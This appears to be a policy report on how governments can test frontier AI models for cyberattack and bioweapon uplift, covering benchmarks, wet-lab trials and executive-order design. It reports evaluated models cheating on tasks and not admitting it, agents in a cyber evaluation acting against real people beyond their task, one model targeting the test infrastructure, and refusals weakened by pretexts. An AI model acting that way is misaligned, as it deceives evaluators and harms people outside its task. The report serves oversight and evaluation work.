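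The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out of the calculation. Other groups get similar figures. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply 4.2 months for software tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months from a cyber study by Lyptus Research. The exact number is uncertain, but all of these estimates are under six months.

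The suite is close to the limit of what it can measure. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Both did so even though UK AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the cap, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models comparable over time, but it makes all of them look weaker than they are.

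Any fixed benchmark, presumably including the NSA's, runs into this problem. A threshold for review can still work, because a model that passes every task is clearly above it. But a higher threshold for release needs tasks that some of the best models still fail. Zero Energy took five months to build and separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot separate the next model from Astra if both solve it every time.

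One alternative is to test models on real software, where nobody knows beforehand what flaws there are to find. The security firm Irregular does this, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Such a test should stay useful for longer, since software always has more flaws. The drawback is that every success produces something an attacker could use, so evaluators have to tell the software's makers and keep the details secret until the makers have fixed the flaw.

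### How a cyber test can mislead

Evaluators can detect weak elicitation by raising the token budget and checking whether the score keeps rising. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most that UK AISI allowed on "The Last Ones", so its average of 22 steps was not its limit. If the score levels off, evaluators can be more confident that they have measured the model's full ability, though different tools could still raise the score.

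A range without active defenders makes an attack look easier than it is. On "The Last Ones" nobody looks for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond. The score doesn't show which actions a security team would have noticed. Evaluators can look for them in the transcripts, but running the test again with defenders is a better check. In April UK AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

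Models also cheat, which can make them look more capable than they are. UK AISI defines cheating as any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution, without assuming that the model means to deceive. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, according to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

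Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, no published result has been inflated by undetected cheating. A government with 30 days to examine a model may be tempted to skip this slow work, even though cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

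Finally, the developer may release a different version from the one that evaluators tested, as happened with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic's partners received the version that finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, whereas UK AISI's April results describe the earlier one. The difference on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but the earlier version had also failed to complete "Cooling Tower". Evaluators can discover such a change only by testing again, so they need to know which version the developer is releasing and have access to it.

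### Keeping a test away from real systems

Several cyber tests in 2026 reached real systems outside the laboratory. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and reassessed the design of its tests.

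These precautions can conflict with good measurement. A capable human attacker has the internet, so UK AISI has sometimes given models access to it to measure their full abilities. For the same reason, it switches off the developer's filters, which would otherwise limit the damage if something went wrong. The Zero Energy runs still gave a clear result without internet access, so a government laboratory could reasonably keep models offline by default and require a senior official to approve each exception.

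The laboratory should also assume any single barrier may fail. Zero Energy's designers overlooked an error in their own simulated network, and a similar error in the barrier around a range could let a model out. The controls that block outside connections should therefore run on machines the model cannot reach, and someone should be able to stop a run in progress. Checking each task beforehand also helps. In UK AISI's starkest example of cheating, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model targeted the institute's own test infrastructure.

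All this takes staff and money. Several UK AISI teams worked on the security changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has a much smaller budget and would probably need similar help from the NSA or CISA before it could run such tests safely.

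## Measuring whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon

A cyber evaluator can let a model attack a simulated company and see whether it takes control. The equivalent experiment in biology would be to make a weapon, so evaluators have to use safer substitutes. They can give the model a written test, have experts question it, or compare how well people plan a project with and without its help. The slowest and most realistic method is a wet-lab trial, in which people do laboratory work with or without a model.

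The methods can give very different results. In 2025 the best models beat most virologists on a written test, but that summer they gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory.

### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, introduced in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get a question right, the test-taker must pick every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would succeed about once in 16 tries on a question with four statements and about once in a thousand on one with ten.

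In the original study, 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post on the lessons of biology trials (2026). Models have since improved. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, more than any expert who had taken the test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in September. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports a score of 57.4% for Mythos Preview.

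These scores have made the test less useful. When models still did worse than experts, a developer could cite a low score as evidence that its model was safe. A high score shows that the model can solve a well-described problem, but not that someone with no training could describe the problem or carry out the solution.

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of several written tests that OpenAI gave Astra. The table compares Astra's results on that test and two others with the expert score that OpenAI uses as a warning line.

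| Test | Questions | Expert score | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work or from colleagues. On that test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined to answer another 16 in full. Its score would be below the experts' if it could have answered none of those 16 correctly, and well above if it could have answered them all. A reviewer can avoid this guesswork by getting a version of the model that does not refuse. Turning off the developer's filters is not enough, because the model may also have been trained to refuse. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than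 90% of the questions on another SecureBio test, which covers human pathogens.

Reviewers also have to check that two scores come from the same test before comparing them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for virology questions without images, and warns against treating them as results on the whole test. It also counts 279 questions in the full set, whereas SecureBio and OpenAI count 322. Developers' reports often omit details that would help with such comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found them weak on examples of the test material and exact elicitation conditions.

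A written test costs a fair amount to create but little to repeat. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology test, $2.9 million. It adds that models now surpass experts on most such tests within months, so the money has to be spent again on new tests.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists talk freely with a model to find out how much dangerous help it will give. SecureBio did this with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when OpenAI gave it access to two pre-release versions for a week with the biological filters off. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the models. SecureBio also ran four written tests and two sets of computer tasks that week.

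The conversations revealed behavior that a test score would not. On dangerous subjects, the models usually gave general ideas but left out practical detail, which SecureBio thought would limit their value to a novice. An experienced scientist might still benefit, being better able to fill in the details. The experts could sometimes weaken a refusal by giving a harmless-sounding reason for their request. In some of the computer tasks, the model output a refusal and then did part of the work anyway.

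Twenty-two hours of expert time is not much, but few people have the right knowledge, and fewer also have a security clearance. Government testers already have some experience with the method. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists red-teaming with CAISI among its biological tests.

Red-teaming can't measure uplift, because it has no comparison group doing the same work without the model. The result also depends on who asks the questions and how hard they try. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could bypass the safeguards, and said it was uncertain how well they would work.

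### Planning studies

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven developers that the institute examined in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

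With groups this small, researchers can detect only very large effects. If each group has nine people, they have an 80% chance of finding a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, which means the average person with the model outscores about nine in ten of those without it. They would often miss a smaller but still worrying difference.

Later results suggest that models do help with written plans. In an Anthropic trial on virology protocols, mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, according to *RSP Evaluations*. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6, so the newer model helped more but still did not produce sound plans.

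*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those without, a little more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. The two groups did about equally well on a test of long virology answers.

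The main weakness of a planning study is that graders have to judge whether a plan would work. They may approve a convincing plan that would fail in the laboratory, or reject a rough one that would succeed after several attempts. These studies also take longer than the two days participants spend on them, because researchers must recruit people, check their backgrounds and train graders. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of 157 people for UK AISI, ran from September 2025 to January 2026 even though it needed no biology laboratory.

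### The wet-lab trial of summer 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

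The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

The five tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the participants made a low-risk virus that cannot replicate on its own. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

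The results for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell growing came closest to significance, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days earlier. The cell-growing difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because people who drop out may differ from those who stay. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

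Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A significance test shows that chance alone could easily have produced this result. If the models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. But chance could also hide a real benefit, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

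The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. To claim that a model gives no dangerous uplift, a government has to decide in advance how much uplift would be dangerous and then check whether the interval excludes it. The interval in this trial excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

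Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the chat models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but the estimate fits the pattern in the individual steps.

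The trial was too small because the novices did much worse than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. At the actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12.4%.

Researchers can estimate how many people they need in each group, *n*, from the two success rates they want to tell apart:

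*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317 people in each group. A slightly more exact formula gives 320 in each group, or 640 in total, roughly four times the number in the trial. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and would need about 250 in each group.

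The number depends heavily on the size of the effect, as the table shows for the same 6.6% starting rate.

| Rise in the success rate | Success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | about 1,640 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 100 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | about 35 |

A repeat of the trial at its original size would therefore detect a fivefold rise but could easily miss a doubling. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that price, a trial of 640 people would cost almost $8 million, compared with the $10 million CAISI receives a year. The real cost would be lower because some costs are fixed. Researchers could also use fewer people if they measured how far participants get through the steps or gave them more than eight weeks.

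### Whether the result still applies

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

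The forecasters then lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently think such trials are relevant to the danger, but they don't expect a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to make an outbreak five times as likely.

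The 2025 models may have done poorly because laboratory work takes hand skills and judgement that text can't teach, or because the models gave bad advice, which newer models might not. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence for the second explanation, drawn from the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The analysis was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND and appeared on 6 November 2026.

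They looked closely at the part of the DNA task where participants choose what to use and how to combine it, which needs no hand skills. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who reached this point as having chosen correctly. Many had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had made a choice that could work. 12 of those 29 completed the task, so their success rate in the hands-on part was 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

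If all 60 had chosen well and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the figures make it hard to blame the result on poor manual skills alone. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

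Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, had already argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that relying on novices' inexperience for protection is a weak security strategy. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model. But the forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Only another trial can settle this, and no research group appears to have published one with 2026 models by early December.

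A new trial would still not reproduce a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it tested the tasks separately. This makes success look easier than it would be. The eight-week limit, the ban on study outside the laboratory and the participants' inexperience with the models make it look harder. Four in ten of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong.

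### Trained and well-funded users

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for studies, but they may not be the most dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic similarly considers the model's help limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons, but is unsure how much it might speed up people with expertise. Anthropic thinks the stronger Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if they had it without safeguards.

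Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, treats organisations that already have laboratories and scientists as a separate case. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report in The Guardian, she says that AI amplifies what such a group already has but does not remove its need for expertise. The same report describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, of researchers trying to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some looked for ways round the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases are not proof that anyone wanted a weapon.

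Measuring uplift for experts needs a different trial. A skilled team might finish a standard task with or without a model, so evaluators would learn little from the success rate. They would have to measure how much time the model saves the team, or whether it lets them solve a problem they couldn't solve without it. METR points out that experts are harder to recruit, that success in original research is harder to define, and that the work needs closer oversight. No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested trained biologists in this way, so governments have little laboratory evidence about how much models help some of the people they have most reason to worry about.

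### Chat models and biological design tools

All the human studies above concern chat models, which answer in text. Biological design tools are a separate kind of AI that learns from biological data and produces biological sequences or predicts the structure and behaviour of molecules. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that scientists have used such models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* adds that a fairly small model can be powerful if it is trained on the right biological data. A rule that selects models by the computing power used in training may therefore miss it.

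A written virology test is the wrong way to judge a design tool, which may be unable to answer questions. Even a specialised model that can answer in text may not score well. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's life-science model, did worse on these biological tests than the general GPT-5.5 Pro because OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or biological threats.

Evaluators can test design ability by asking a model to predict the results of completed experiments. OpenAI now uses four such tests, and Astra scored below the company's warning line on all four. The approach is quick and needs no new laboratory work, but a good prediction about a known molecule is only indirect evidence that the model could design a dangerous one.

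An AI agent can also operate an AI design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. SecureBio tests this with nine computer tasks, but it could conclude little about GPT-5.5 because the model refused most of them.

### What fits into 30 days

A wet-lab trial cannot fit into the 30 days that the American order allows for a review. If Active Site had received a model on the first day of its trial, it would have been just past the halfway point on day 30, with no results to report. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Four people had also spent more than a year on the project.

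Developers release models much faster than that. METR counted four new frontier models released during the eight-week trial. Participants received one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before it ended. By December 2026, the models they started with were at least 17 months old, and OpenAI alone had since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra.

METR therefore proposes running wet-lab trials on a schedule separate from model releases, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check the faster tests that each new model gets. Once a trial has participants, adding another model is fairly simple. The United Kingdom may soon be able to afford this. In autumn 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.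 Two trials a year, at $1.9 million each, would take a small part of its budget.

Within 30 days, a reviewer who has experts, graders and vetted participants ready could still do a good deal:

1. In the first week, run written tests and computer tasks on a version of the model that does not refuse, then on the version the developer plans to release. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 shows that this is feasible.
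2. In the second week, have experts from several fields question both versions, and have other specialists try to defeat the safeguards.
3. In the third week, run a two-day planning study. With 26 people in each group it could detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, much smaller than Anthropic's groups of 8 to 10 could.
4. In the last week, grade the plans and compare the results with the developer's own studies, including any that it has not published.

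The reviewer could also reuse the 2025 trial, whose records show which questions novices asked and where the models misled them. Asking a new model the same questions would take days and would show whether it still makes the mistakes that held the novices back. Good answers would not prove that novices could now do the work, but they would be a reason to stop relying on the 2025 result.

Whether a government can wait for the next wet-lab trial depends partly on how the developer will release the model. If a trial finds a problem with a closed model six months after release, the developer can still tighten its safeguards. METR says its proposal does not work for releases that cannot be reversed. The release of an open model cannot be reversed, so the reviewer has to decide whether to allow it based on the faster tests.

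## Deciding whether a cyber testing regime should also cover biology

Officials designate models under Executive Order 14409 by their cyber capabilities alone, so they don't have to review a model that is dangerous only in biology. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on AI and biotechnology (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), criticises the order for leaving this risk out.

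The gap may be fairly narrow for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to be strong in both fields. But a model can become dangerous in one field before the other. In August 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 "High" for biological capability but did not give it that rating for hacking. Less than six months earlier, it had rated GPT-4.5 "Medium" for biological capability. Because the NSA's threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it would cover a model like GPT-5.

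The order limits what triggers a review more clearly than what reviewers may examine. Once a developer has handed over a covered model, no clause forbids officials to ask it about biological viruses, although the terms of access might. During the 30-day review, officials could therefore run a biological test on a model that is strong in both cyber and biology. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review, so officials may already have done this without the public knowing.

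The gap is widest for biological design tools, which cannot hack. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on 9 trillion nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), and anyone can download it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3% of such biological models have any safeguards. To cover most of the downloadable ones, the government would have to add a biological trigger and also extend the framework that officials wrote under the order, which reportedly leaves out open models.

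### Biological testing by agreement since 2024

American officials already test models for biological risk, but they do so under agreements with developers, not under the June 2026 order. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The order therefore separated subjects that government testers had been examining together.

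Older policies still support testing models for biological risks. In National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, President Biden directed NIST to test whether models could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. President Trump left the memorandum in place when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyber risks.

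The testing centre also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its founding members in 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department and several of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from across the government can join the centre's evaluations through this taskforce, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Most of the agencies that a wider review would need are therefore already working together.

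CAISSI has continued to build tests outside cyber. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, such as how to carry out a process that could produce either a useful or a harmful material. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model got roughly 67% right. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

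No rule connects this work to a model's release. Extending the release process to biology would require an official to consider CAISSI's biological findings before launch.

### The case for adding biology

The main argument for covering biology is the scale of the possible harm. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital or a power grid, but a pathogen copies itself, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think a single successful biological attack could kill millions of people.

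One answer is that such an attack is very unlikely. The forecasters who had seen the results of the 2025 laboratory trial put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at about 0.2%. But if such an outbreak killed a million people, a 0.2% annual chance would mean an average of 2,000 deaths a year. The severity argument is therefore hard to dismiss, although it supports testing only if a test would reduce the risk.

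Defences against disease are slow. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to every customer, while a vaccine takes months at best to develop and then has to be given to people. This seems to make early testing more important in biology than in cybersecurity.

However, slow defences also make a 30-day review less useful. A bank can fix many flaws in a month, so the cyber review helps even if no model fails. A vaccine developer can do much less in that time. The benefit of a biological review therefore depends almost entirely on how officials and AI developers respond to a bad result, such as by strengthening the safeguards, admitting fewer users or cancelling the release. A government that added biology to the order without specifying what follows a bad result would gain little beyond information.

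Some of the strongest warnings have come from developers. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the models fell short of its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. OpenAI has endorsed three bills in Congress that it says would help prevent AI from speeding up biological threats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*.

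Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also describe an exercise from Anthropic's system card in which pairs of generalist biologists used the models to design beneficial experiments. Expert graders rated the designs as good as or better than those of specialist teams. One pair spent about 16 hours on a task that the graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI, which is 20 to 48 times as long at eight hours a day. This comparison is uncertain because it relies on the graders' estimate rather than the time an unaided team took on the same task. The models also invented citations and recovered poorly from mistakes.

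Officials who depend on these warnings learn nothing about a developer that tests badly or keeps its results private. That remains true even if, as a sceptic could reply, companies benefit from describing their products as powerful and a developer that issues warnings is evidently testing already. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants the government to be able to see such risks for itself. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien's collection of responses to the order, he proposes that designation should also depend on a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and on how far it can speed up AI research.

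Others expect an emergency soon. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops virology benchmarks, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that his organisation anticipates "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". The same article cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chat models, including to design explosives. This is evidence that violent groups are willing to use AI, but a bomb is much easier to make than a biological weapon.

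### The case for keeping the order to cyber

The most technical objection is that biological tests are less reliable than cyber tests. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues support biological testing but call the ability to evaluate these risks "a lagging rather than a leading indicator". Nguyen says in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that even the cyber designation is hard to define, because a model that seems unremarkable on its own may become powerful when someone connects it to other tools. The same problem arises with a chat model that can operate a biological design tool.

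This is a good reason not to fail a model on a written test alone. It is a weaker reason not to select models for a closer look, since a mistaken selection delays the developer by a few weeks but doesn't block the product. More funding could also improve the measurements. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2026) says the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate such risks.

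Staff may be harder to find than money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and the government has lost many of the people who would do the work. The White House cut its biosecurity team when Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so it is also unclear who would do the hiring.

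Biological reviews need not require many people. If developers submitted 12 models a year and each review occupied eight specialists for four weeks, the reviews would take 384 person-weeks, or about eight full-time jobs. But it would be difficult to find eight people who understand both dangerous pathogens and AI models and have a security clearance. Joe O'Brien of IAPS suggests that the government clear a reserve of experts in advance. He proposes this for emergencies, but the same experts could also help with reviews in busy months.

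Biologists, by contrast, worry that wider testing would lead to restrictions on their research. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical innovation, which would itself harm national security. Scientists have resisted restrictions before. When Google DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold 3, a tool that predicts the structure of molecules, leading researchers objected in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the code and weights.

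Testing a model does not stop anyone from using it, but a developer may respond to a bad result by blocking so many questions that vaccine researchers can't do ordinary work. Some of this disruption is unavoidable because the same knowledge can be used to make both vaccines and weapons. A rule that lets vetted scientists keep their access can reduce the disruption but not eliminate it.

Another objection is that governments have better places to intervene, such as the sale of custom DNA. Most people who want custom DNA buy it from companies that can check both the order and the customer. This screening works whichever AI model a customer has used, including an open model that nobody can withdraw. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan would require federally funded institutions to buy from companies that screen, and would rely on enforcement rather than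 voluntary promises.

Screening DNA orders would be a convincing alternative to testing models if it were in place. A 2024 policy applied only to recipients of federal funds. In May 2025 Trump ordered a revision, due that August, but The Jerusalem Post reports that none has appeared. Desktop machines now let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a company, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues doubt that screening would stop a state. A government should want screening whatever it decides about testing models, but it cannot yet rely on screening as a substitute.

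The last objection is political, because adding biology would give officials another reason to hold up a model. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress already considers the system a form of licensing in practice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks similar mechanisms could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Keeping biology out of the order's text may be poor protection against this. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that classification gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Officials could add biology quietly, and developers would have no published scope to hold them to. A public list of the risks under review and a fixed time limit would help people who fear licensing more than leaving biology out of the text.

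### How the two threats differ

A government that includes biology cannot copy the cyber process unchanged. The table compares cyber and biological threats on the points that affect the regime's design.

| Question | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Do defenders gain from a few weeks of early access? | Yes, they can find and repair flaws in their own systems | Only a little, since most defences take months or years |
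| Can anyone repair the harm? | Often, with software patches and backups | Rarely, and a pathogen may keep spreading |
| How do testers verify success? | A program checks whether the attack worked | Experts grade plans, or researchers run slow trials with safe substitutes |
| Who holds the secret knowledge? | Intelligence agencies, security firms and criminals | Defence and Energy Department laboratories and foreign weapons programmes, though much is in published research |
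| Who is likely to attack? | Many criminals, and states | Few groups, because there is little profit in it |
| Who pays for defence? | Largely companies, which are often the victims | Mostly governments |

The last two rows, which follow Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, also affect how officials should revise thresholds. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so if officials set a cyber threshold too high, they will probably find out within months. Biological attacks are so rare that a threshold could be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Officials therefore need to revise a biological threshold using new trials rather than wait for incidents.

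Biology findings can also stay dangerous for longer than cyber findings. A software flaw loses much of its value to attackers once a tester reports it to the manufacturer and customers install the repair. But when a tester finds that a model can explain a missing step in making a weapon, no manufacturer can issue a repair, and the explanation may stay dangerous for decades. Biology reviewers would therefore have to share fewer details with the developer, perhaps only the subject and the type of question, which makes it harder for the developer to fix the problem or dispute the finding.

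### Whether "trusted partners" makes sense in biology

A hospital that gets early access to a covered model can use it to fix its own software, but it has nothing comparable to fix if the model's special ability is virology.

Companies that make DNA to order come closest, because they could check whether their screening would recognise the kinds of sequence that the model can design and, if not, improve it within weeks. Vaccine developers and public-health laboratories would benefit too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to speed up the design of medical countermeasures, flag unusual patterns of disease and help establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. But these benefits build up over years of use, so a laboratory loses little if it gets the model at the same time as everyone else.

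Giving more biologists access also carries a risk, because a trustworthy public-health laboratory may still employ an untrustworthy person. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite the 2001 anthrax attacks as an example of the harm that a single insider with access to a laboratory can do.

In biology, a trusted partner should therefore have lasting access to capabilities that the public does not get, rather than just earlier access to the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already vet users for access to advanced capabilities. The government could set minimum standards for vetting both institutions and individual scientists.

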